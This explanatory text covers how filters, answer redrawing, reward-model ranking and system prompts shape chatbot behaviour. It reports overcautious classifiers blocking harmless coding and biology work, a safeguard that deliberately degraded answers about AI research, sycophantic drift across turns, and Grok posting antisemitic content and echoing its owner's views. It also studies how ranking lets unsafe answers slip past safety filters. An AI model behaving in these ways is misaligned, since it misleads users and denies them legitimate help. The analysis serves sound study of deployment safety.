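
When a filter rejects an answer, the software can block it and return an error, cut it off partway, or replace it with a stock message. It can also draw another answer from the same model or send the request to a different model. The operator's choice among these options can give users quite different impressions of a model, even with the same filter.

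Suppose a model responds to a question about medicines in one of four ways, with the invented probabilities in the "no filter" column below, and the filter catches every dangerous answer.

| What the user sees | No filter | Replace with a stock message | Redraw until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, safe advice | 30% | 30% | 37.5% |
| General advice | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| A refusal written by the model | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
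| Dangerous advice | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The stock message | 0% | 20% | 0% |

If the stock message reads like a refusal, users see refusals 30% of the time, and two thirds of these come from the filter.

Redrawing removes the dangerous answers and leaves the others in their original proportions. To see why, let q be the probability that a single draw passes, and p(y) the probability that the model produces a particular acceptable answer y. The software returns y on the first draw with probability p(y). It returns y on the second draw with probability (1 − q) × p(y), because the first draw must have failed, and so on. The total is

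p(y) × (1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = p(y) / q

This is the model's own distribution conditioned on passing the filter. The software always makes one draw, makes a second with probability 1 − q, a third with probability (1 − q)², and so on, so the average number of draws is the sum of the same series, 1/q. In the medicines example, q is 0.8, so the average is 1.25 draws.

The average number of draws per prompt can be much higher than the overall pass rate suggests. If half the prompts always yield an acceptable answer and the other half do so in 10% of draws, the average is 5.5 draws, because the difficult prompts need ten each on average. Dividing one by the overall pass rate of 55% would give only 1.8. When only 1% of answers to a prompt pass, a limit of ten draws finds an acceptable one less than 10% of the time. Software that redraws therefore needs a fallback when it reaches its limit,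 usually a stock message.

Redrawing can also make a model seem much more cautious than it is. Suppose a model answers some request harmfully 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. With a perfect filter and no limit on draws, every user gets a refusal written by the model, and someone who collected these replies would conclude that the model always refuses. With an imperfect filter, some harmful answers still get through, so redrawing has the same ceiling as selection with a faulty verifier.

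### Ranking the answers that pass

Many systems filter the candidate answers first and then rank the rest, as LaMDA did. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that the ranking can make the filter's mistakes matter more. In the procedure they study, a safety classifier filters the candidates, a reward model ranks those that pass, and the software returns nothing if none pass. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passed the filter but is unsafe.

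They divide the failure into two stages, contamination and amplification. Contamination happens when the filter lets some unsafe answers through. On prompts where few answers pass, the same average filter error can do more damage, because the mistakes make up a larger share of the answers that pass. Amplification happens when the reward model scores those unsafe answers above the safe ones. If 2.5% of the answers that pass are unsafe and the reward model ranks all of them above every safe answer, the top-ranked of 16 passing answers is unsafe 33% of the time. If it ranks them all below the safe answers, the top-ranked answer is practically never unsafe.

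An unsafe answer doesn't need a high score on average for amplification to happen, because with many candidates only the highest scores matter. In a toy problem from Wachi and colleagues, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. The safe answers that pass have an average score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe ones average only 0.2, but their standard deviation is 1. This gives the following numbers of passing answers per 100,000 draws:

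| Score | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 39,000 | 1,000 |
| Above 1.2 | 887 | 159 |
| Above 1.4 | 53 | 115 |
| Above 1.6 | 1 | 81 |

Safe answers outnumber unsafe ones 39 to 1 overall, but above a score of 1.6 there are about 65 unsafe answers for every safe one. In the simulation, unsafe answers rose from 2.3% of those returned with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192 candidates, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When the software instead chose at random among the passing answers, the unsafe share stayed close to its starting level.

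Wachi and colleagues prove that the unsafe share approaches 100% as the number of candidates, n, grows, under a general condition. There must be a cut-off score, which can rise with n, such that a large batch almost never contains a safe answer that passes the filter and scores above the cut-off, but almost always contains an unsafe answer that does. This condition can hold however rarely the filter errs, but rarer errors take more candidates to find. If one draw in a million is an unsafe answer that passes and outscores every safe one, the software must draw about a million candidates to have a 63% chance of returning an unsafe answer. Few products would draw that many, so a more accurate filter is still worth having.

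To test this with language models, the team took 714 prompts from three public benchmarks of harmful requests and drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The filter was Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, and an answer needed a safety score of at least 0.95 to pass. Two public reward models, Beaver and Skywork, each ranked the answers that passed. To determine which answers were unsafe, the team used another classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, and treated its labels as correct.

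With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 256, the share rose to 13.4% if Beaver did the ranking and fell to 6.8% if Skywork did. An unsafe answer can win in two ways, and the team measured each (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding):

| Why the returned answer was unsafe | One candidate | 256, ranked by Beaver | 256, ranked by Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
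| No safe answer had passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outranked every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With a single candidate there is nothing to rank, so the 9.1% is all contamination. With 256 candidates, at least one safe answer nearly always passed the filter, which is why the first row falls to 1.6%. Whether the software returned a safe answer then depended on the reward model. Both tests used the same candidates and filter decisions, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from the ranking. Beaver is the helpfulness model from a project that scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. That may be why it so often scored a useful answer to a harmful request higher than a safe one.

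The increase under Beaver also appeared with another filter, Google's ShieldGemma, but was smaller. As the number of candidates grew, the returned answers scored higher with Beaver but did worse on a separate rating by GPT-5-mini that penalised unsafe and unhelpful answers.

The percentages apply to prompts designed to elicit harm and leave out cases in which no candidate passed, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see an unsafe answer. They also depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes. The comparison between the two reward models is stronger evidence than either total, although a reward model could still look worse than it is if it favoured safe answers that HarmBench mislabels as unsafe.

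Wachi and colleagues also tried a gentler ranking, based on the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues, and proved an upper limit on the share of unsafe answers it returns that doesn't grow with n. With the Skywork reward model, the gentler ranking returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for ordinary ranking. Skywork tended to rank unsafe answers below safe ones, so ordinary ranking, which favours high scores more strongly, removed more of them. A developer would need to know how the reward model ranks unsafe answers that the filter misses before choosing between the two.

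### One model behind two sets of filters

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different filters. According to Anthropic's announcement of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos differs only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. Because Mythos also has filters, comparing the two products measures only the effect of stricter filters.

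Anthropic explained the arrangement when it launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. The classifiers are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. As Anthropic describes them, these classifiers react to the request rather than check a finished answer, so they are not strictly output filters. The effect on the user is the same, because the reply doesn't come from the model they chose.

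Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. It did not report what share of the triggers were mistaken. The rate per session can also be higher than the rate per message, because a session can contain many messages. For example, a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of messages will interrupt 4.9% of harmless ten-message sessions.

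Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5 to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry, because it wanted to release the model quickly and was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. Many of the harmless requests that the model handed over were therefore not classification errors. Even a classifier that identified biology perfectly would flag requests from many students and doctors, since most people who ask about biology mean no harm.

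Over the following months, Anthropic changed the filters several times. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, it had a new classifier that Anthropic said flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it still blocked work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also be used to cause harm. A programmer could therefore have thought the product was becoming more restrictive while a biologist thought it was becoming less so.

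Another of Fable 5's safeguards concerned AI research. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) describes Fable 5 as giving degraded responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic later changed this safeguard to hand over to an Opus model instead, according to the change log of its system card. Users can recognise a handover if the software announces it, but a deliberately weakened answer is harder to spot because it looks like the best the model can do.

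Filters can also lower a product's benchmark scores. In a September table from Anthropic, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) says the cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

When the software hands tasks to another model, the gap in scores equals the share of tasks handed over, multiplied by the difference between the two models' success rates on those tasks. If Mythos solved 90% of them and the fallback model 60%, a gap of 5.1 points would mean that the software had handed over 17% of all tasks. These success rates are invented, but they show that the gap can be small even when the software intervenes often. In its own cybersecurity tests of Fable 5, Anthropic had the software block flagged requests instead of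 passing them to Opus 4.8, so the tests did not partly measure Opus. Fable made no progress on the tasks.

The quality of these filters now affects whether Anthropic releases new advanced models. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in their general release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (WORLD, 2026) reports that it will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

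Anthropic could catch more misuse by making its existing classifiers' thresholds stricter, but this would block more harmless coding and biology questions. To reduce both kinds of error at once, it needs more accurate classifiers. During a pause in general release, it could also do what it did with Mythos and offer a model with looser filters to vetted customers.

### Refusals that the model did not write

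In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer". Its reply stopped at the name, and an error message appeared. Journalists soon found other names with the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. Users reported that the same models could write the names when accessed through OpenAI's programming interface, so the cause was in the app's software, not the models.

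In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, users of its chatbot app saw it begin to answer questions about subjects such as the treatment of journalists in China. The app then erased the text and displayed a message that the question was beyond its scope. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so Wired could compare the app with copies of the model running on another company's servers and on its own computer. The copies did not erase their answers, so the erasures came from the app's filter and were not refusals by the model. But the copies still avoided some political questions and answered others in line with the Chinese government's position, which suggests that training had also shaped the model's answers.

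A filter can mislead users about a model's ability as well as its willingness to answer. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, many users insisted that it had become less capable. Paddo writes that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights were the same, but a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised to tell users about every handover, but people can overlook a notice during a long coding session, and a test script that saves only the answers would not record it.

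Users can look for signs that a filter has intervened. Text that disappears from the screen is strong evidence, because a model cannot remove tokens that the software has already displayed. A message with identical wording every time is weaker evidence, since training can also teach a model a standard refusal. Developers often get a code that gives the reason an answer ended. OpenAI's programming interface has one for content filtering. Anthropic's uses the code "refusal" when a classifier stops an answer partway, even though the model was still answering.

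The best way to test a filter's effect is to send the same question to the same model with different filters. Few outsiders can do this with Fable and Mythos, because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (2026) compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 instead. The study put harmless questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to Fable 5 and counted how many the classifier blocked. If Opus answers a question and Fable doesn't, the classifier is the likely cause, though the two models might also differ in what they refuse. The paper describes its rates as a snapshot, because the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change without the model changing. For biology questions, a rate measured at the June launch would have been out of date by August.

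## System prompts and other text added before the model answers

The system prompt puts the operator's instructions at the start of the context, before the model answers, whereas filters and selectors act on answers the model has already written. Markers in the context label each part as coming from the operator, the user or the model. These markers are tokens, so the network has to learn what they mean in training.

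### How a prompt changes every candidate

Each token's probability depends on both the system prompt s and the user's message u, and so does their product, the probability of the whole answer y:

p(y | s, u) = Π p(token i | s, u, earlier tokens)

Changing the text added before an answer can change the probability of every token in the answer. Suppose an instruction to write formally makes each token of a formal 100-token answer 5% more likely, given the tokens before it. The whole answer becomes 1.05^100, or about 130, times as likely. Best-of-16 sampling can multiply an answer's probability by at most 16, but prompts have no such limit.

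The selector can only choose from the answers the model generates, and the prompt changes how likely each kind of answer is. If a kind of answer appears once in a thousand draws, sixteen candidates have a 1.6% chance of including at least one. If a line added to the system prompt raises its frequency to 30%, that chance rises to 99.7%. A prompt can also leave the selector with no good answer to choose, as happened when Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and it produced no truthful candidates in response to some misconceptions.

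A model sometimes repeats text from its system prompt almost unchanged. Anthropic added an example to Claude Fable 5.1's prompt in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a very fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports that he sent Fable 5.1 the same request and it offered the axolotl in nearly the same words. The model is unlikely to have produced that animal by chance.

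### Ranking the operator above the user

A system prompt typically sets the model's role, task, output format and some safety rules, according to *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions. If a user's request breaks those rules, the model has to favour one side. Developers train it to put the operator's instructions first, then the user's, then any in retrieved pages or tool outputs.

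*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train models to follow system prompts. The researchers started with pairs of system and user prompts and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. They then trained a model by reinforcement learning, and to earn its reward the model had to work out how the two instructions were related. The unaltered half is important because a model that saw only conflicts could learn to ignore users altogether. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists other methods, such as adding a signal to the input that identifies the source of each segment, and training models to ignore instructions inside data. Little is known about how companies train their commercial models to follow system prompts.

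All of this training changes probabilities, so an instruction not to use a word only makes the word less likely, whereas a filter whose code blocks the word always stops it. A model that obeys an instruction in 99% of replies has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 replies. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can give the user's request too much weight internally, even though the operator's instruction should take priority.

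A model can disobey an instruction for several reasons, which *Control Illusion* (2025) tried to separate. The paper first tested whether each model could follow each instruction by itself. It then put two conflicting instructions together in the user's message to see which one the model tended to follow when neither had priority, and finally moved one of them into the system prompt. The second test was needed because, if a model tends to write in lower case anyway, its obedience to a system prompt that demands lower case is not evidence that it gives the operator priority. The paper concluded that separating system and user messages did not establish a reliable order of priority in the models it tested.

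### Dates, memories, reminders and rewritten requests

The system prompt is often a template that software fills in for each chat. The software has to supply the date because a network has no clock. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page that gives the prompt in English, has a slot for the current date next to a statement that the model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. The 9 November version also includes later news, such as the suspension of Fable 5 in June, and a note that a request may have reached Opus 5 because a safeguard redirected the user from Fable. The network could not otherwise know about the redirect.

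The context can also include data about the user. Claude has memory across chats, which Anthropic turns on by default for individual plans. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) tested the effect of such data by adding a neurodivergent user's profile, with directives on how to respond, to the system prompts of two models. Answers grew by an average of 84 tokens and 2.2 headings. The profile without the directives also changed most of the measured features.

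Software can add text in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's prompt lists six reminders that its software may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met. One helps the model keep to its instructions in long conversations. The software appends this reminder to the user's message, so the user's turn includes text the user didn't write.

Software can also rewrite the request. For example, when OpenAI added its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, a language model expanded each request into a longer, more detailed prompt for the image model. OpenAI's programming interface did the same and returned the revised prompt to developers. An unexpected detail in a picture could therefore come from the rewriting, which developers could check by reading the revised prompt.

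An AI company's software may add text to a developer's prompt even when the developer uses the programming interface instead of the chat app. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in its comparison *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that xAI has published prefixes its software injects when developers use Grok this way.

### Grok in May 2025

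Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said the company had reversed it (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

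On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim without evidence, in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so when a baseball podcast asked about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics. Another user got a similar reply when trying to confirm the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

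xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) adds that whoever did it had got around the company's review process, and that xAI did not name the person. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

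The pattern of replies fits this account. One topic suddenly appeared in replies to unrelated questions and then suddenly disappeared, as would be expected if someone added a line to every context and someone else removed it. Replacing the network with another version could also cause a sudden change, so the pattern alone does not prove xAI right. xAI's explanation also does not cover everything Grok posted that month. Grok expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis had murdered, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was the cause.

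### Grok in July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI edited Grok's public prompt to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the directive that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused the bot's replies that evening. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

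Late that Friday, xAI published a different and more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. The company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to "an upstream code path for @grok" had added deprecated instructions on how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July, around the time that, by Czopek's account, Grok began disowning its earlier posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying language model.

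The company said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three lines responsible. In the first, it had described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In the second, it had told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and in the third, to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to give an engaging answer, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

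Journalists had been discussing lines other than these. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of these does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Anyone who had looked for the cause in the public prompt was therefore missing at least part of the text. The corrected version restored the public prompt's line about politically incorrect claims and added a requirement for empirical evidence.

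xAI's explanation works best for threads that already contained extremist posts, since the bot had orders to match their tone. It is less convincing for Nazi references that Grok made without prompting, which Engadget says happened in some cases.

### What removing lines can show

An ablation removes one part of a system and tests what changes. To test one line of a prompt, testers can keep the model, the users' posts and the sampling settings fixed, generate many replies with and without the line, and compare how often a bad behaviour appears. If the behaviour is much rarer without the line, the line contributed to it. This is far better evidence than guessing from the prompt's wording which line is responsible.

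The result depends on the other lines, though. Here are invented rates of extremist replies for a prompt with two suspect lines, A and B, in two cases.

| Lines left in | The lines work only together | Either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 1% | 10% |
| B only | 1% | 10% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the first case, removing either line cuts the rate from 10% to 1%, so each seems responsible for nearly all of the problem. In the second, removing either line alone changes nothing, so a tester who removed one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither line causes the problem. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 8 for three lines to over a million for twenty.

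Detecting rare behaviour also takes many samples. If 1% of replies are extremist, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, so a clean batch after removing a line is weak evidence that the removal worked. It takes about 300 replies to bring that chance down to 5%. xAI did not give rates or say how many replies it had tested, so outsiders can't judge how sure it should have been about the three lines.

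xAI's ablation kept the model fixed, so it cannot show whether another model would have reacted the same way. A different model given the same three lines and thread might have written a rude joke, or refused. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the language models behind chatbots initially train on unfiltered online data, and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, and that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. The instructions and the training may both have been necessary. To separate their effects, xAI would have had to give the same instructions and posts to several models, and it reported no such test.

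The bot's better behaviour afterwards is only weak evidence that its instructions had caused the problem, because xAI also launched a new model, Grok 4, the same week, on 9 July. Grok 4 soon showed faults of its own. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison, it did the latter because it reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and should align itself with the company. xAI dealt with both faults by editing the prompt. A prompt edit can evidently suppress a fault that wasn't written into the prompt, so the success of an edit doesn't show where the fault came from.

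### Experiments that vary the prompt and keep the model

Researchers can learn more from an experiment they fully control than from an investigation after the fact. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. The researchers wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. They wrote each at three levels of clarity, from a vague statement to explicit rules with a default for doubtful cases, and in three wordings. Thirteen models then answered the same questions under all these prompts.

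If a prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at recognising them or may simply be more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, can distinguish these two explanations. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve.

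d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. The table gives partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| What varied | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
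| The prompt's priority | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| The prompt's clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The effect of clarity on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, is small enough to be chance. Prompts therefore mostly changed how readily models refused, much as moving a filter's threshold changes how much it blocks without improving its classifier. All thirteen models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts, where c (the threshold for refusing) averaged 0.302, than under "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.553. At the average d′ of about 2.37, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

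The prompts made the intended behaviour more common but did not guarantee it. Clarification rose from 32% of replies under the other prompts to 47% under prompts that asked for it, and refusals rose from 15.5% to 20.8% under "refuse" prompts. These percentages don't measure how reliably the prompts were followed, because many of the requests gave no reason to clarify or refuse.

The study has two main weaknesses. The three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each in the refusal tests, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open-weight models. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies, and its labels matched one person's on 69% of the 105 replies that person checked. The direction of the main result is more trustworthy than the exact effect sizes, since it held in all thirteen models and when Gupta and Tanwisuth compared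 the models on matched questions.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how system prompts change a model's internal activations. They gave 17 open models 100 general questions with and without each of 20 system prompts, and counted a layer as changed if the similarity between its activations in the two cases fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50% of layers on average and formatting instructions 45%, but safety instructions changed only 7%, about the same as a nearly empty prompt. A prompt telling the model it had no restrictions produced almost the same pattern as the safety prompts.

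The researchers conclude that models register safety instructions but act on them only superficially, and that this explains why safety rules in a prompt are fragile. But the questions covered tasks such as factual recall and creative writing. A safety instruction has little effect on an answer when nobody asks for anything dangerous, whereas a Shakespearean persona changes every sentence. The experiment may therefore understate how much safety instructions change the response to a harmful request.

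How much a prompt matters also depends on the task. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 43% of the variation in how similar outputs were on the GSM8K word problems, but under 2% on the exam questions of MMLU. A worked solution can take many forms, while most MMLU questions have one standard answer. Similarity of wording is a different matter from correctness, however, and studies of accuracy report mixed effects:

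- In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), prompts describing a highly conscientious personality led to an average score of 0.846 in one comparison, against 0.700 for prompts describing a careless one. The gap is 1.78 standard deviations, measured against the variation between rewordings and repeat runs.
- *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) raised a small Qwen model's success rate on Java tasks from 29.6% to 35.2% with a more structured prompt. In the same few-shot setting, changing the prompt had no significant effect on Python.
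- *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that instructions about role and style went with lower accuracy, sometimes because the model put style ahead of the task.

A prompt tuned for one model may not suit the next. Anthropic removed 80% of Claude Code's system prompt when it moved to the Fable 5 generation. Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar says in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that the new models work better with a smaller prompt and that examples tend to constrain them. This is a developer's report, not a controlled test, but it is a reason to doubt that xAI's three lines would have had the same effect on every model.

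### Which prompts the public can read

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that, of eight companies, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chat products. Anthropic had done so since August 2024 and xAI since the May incident. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can write its system prompt, but the institute noted in July 2025 that Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose the prompts they used in their own services. OpenAI is a partial exception, because Willison (2026) was able to quote the base instructions for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool, Codex.

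Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. This conflicts with the institute's entry for xAI, though the two sources may define publishing differently. xAI had a public collection of prompts in July 2025, but its staff updated it by hand, and it lacked a line that the company blamed for the worst incident.

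Anthropic also publishes only part of its system prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that, for current models, the company releases one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. The published prompt names the mid-conversation reminders but omits their wording. Willison found no published prompts for Claude Code or the office tool Cowork. He also found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending abusive conversations, although the published prompt no longer mentioned them. According to the model's output, the rules came from separate blocks for tools, memory and search. Models can be wrong about their own context, but this account fits Anthropic's statement that unpublished versions exist.

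European rules may lead companies to disclose more to regulators. Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign include the system prompt in a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The public doesn't necessarily see these reports.

A published prompt is useful even if it is incomplete. Anthropic does not apply its chat prompt to developers who use its programming interface, so a researcher can send the same model a question with and without the published text and compare many sampled answers. The same method can help explain changes between versions. Fable 5.1's prompt has a new section against reproducing song lyrics, and a user who gets more refusals might blame the prompt, but the network also changed in that release. Running Fable 5.1 with the old prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the new text.

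## How selection and filtering shape a whole conversation

As a chat goes on, the conversation itself, including the chatbot's earlier replies, makes up more of the context. If the software chooses each reply from several candidates, the context normally contains only the ones it chose. The next reply continues from those, so a choice at the first turn can still affect the reply at the tenth.

### An example with two states

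Suppose a model agrees with the user in 10% of replies that follow a disagreement and in 20% of replies that follow an agreement. In the long run, the share a of agreeing replies has to satisfy

a = 0.10 × (1 − a) + 0.20 × a

which gives a = 0.10 / 0.90, or 11%. Now let the software use best-of-4, with a score that spreads the agreeing answers evenly over its top half. The winner comes from the top half 93.75% of the time instead of 50%, which multiplies both rates by 1.875. The model now agrees in 18.75% of replies after a disagreement and 37.5% after an agreement. The long-run share is 0.1875 / 0.8125, or 23%.

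Most of this increase is the ordinary effect of selection, since 11.1% times 1.875 is 20.8%. The other 2.2 points come from feedback, because when more replies agree, more of the next replies follow an agreement. Feedback matters far more when each reply influences the next more strongly. In every row below, a single draw agrees 10% of the time after a disagreement.

| Single draw agrees after an agreement | Long-run share, one draw | Long-run share, best of 4 | Points due to feedback |
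|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18.8% | 0 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 23.1% | 2.2 |
| 35% | 13.3% | 35.3% | 10.3 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 75% | 43.8 |

In the last row, best-of-4 raises the chance that the chatbot agrees again after agreeing once to 93.75%. Once it starts agreeing, it continues for 16 replies on average, compared with two without selection. A tester who looked only at first replies would miss this. If the chance of agreement in the first reply is the same as after a disagreement, the chatbot agrees 18.75% of the time in every row, but by the fifth reply the rate in the last row is 57%.

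### How strongly earlier replies influence later ones

Chatbots' positions drift in real tests. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports tests in which a language model played users who argued for a view, and a judge model labelled the chatbot's position after each of five turns. Only 31.5% of 289 conversations kept the same label throughout. In 44.0%, the chatbot's position didn't match the user's at first but did by the end. Some of the changes may be labelling errors by the judge model. If it mislabelled one reply in twenty at random, 23% of conversations in which the chatbot's position stayed the same would appear to contain a change.

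The experiment also combines the influence of the user's continued arguing with that of the chatbot's earlier concessions. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a study, SycEval, which found that a model that has yielded to a user once often keeps agreeing in later turns. This finding fits the two-state example, although a user who keeps arguing could produce the same pattern.

Researchers can isolate the influence of earlier replies by deleting them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real chats from public collections. Four models answered the next message with either the full history or a shortened one, and GPT-5 judged the answers. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full replies or better. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly.

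A model's earlier replies can cause errors in its later ones. In one chat, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping data, and later asked to use a different method, t-SNE, instead. With the UMAP code in its context, the model copied over a distance measure that didn't belong in the new program, causing a bug. It wrote the t-SNE program correctly when the earlier code was left out. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and they found that style also carries over from one reply to the next.

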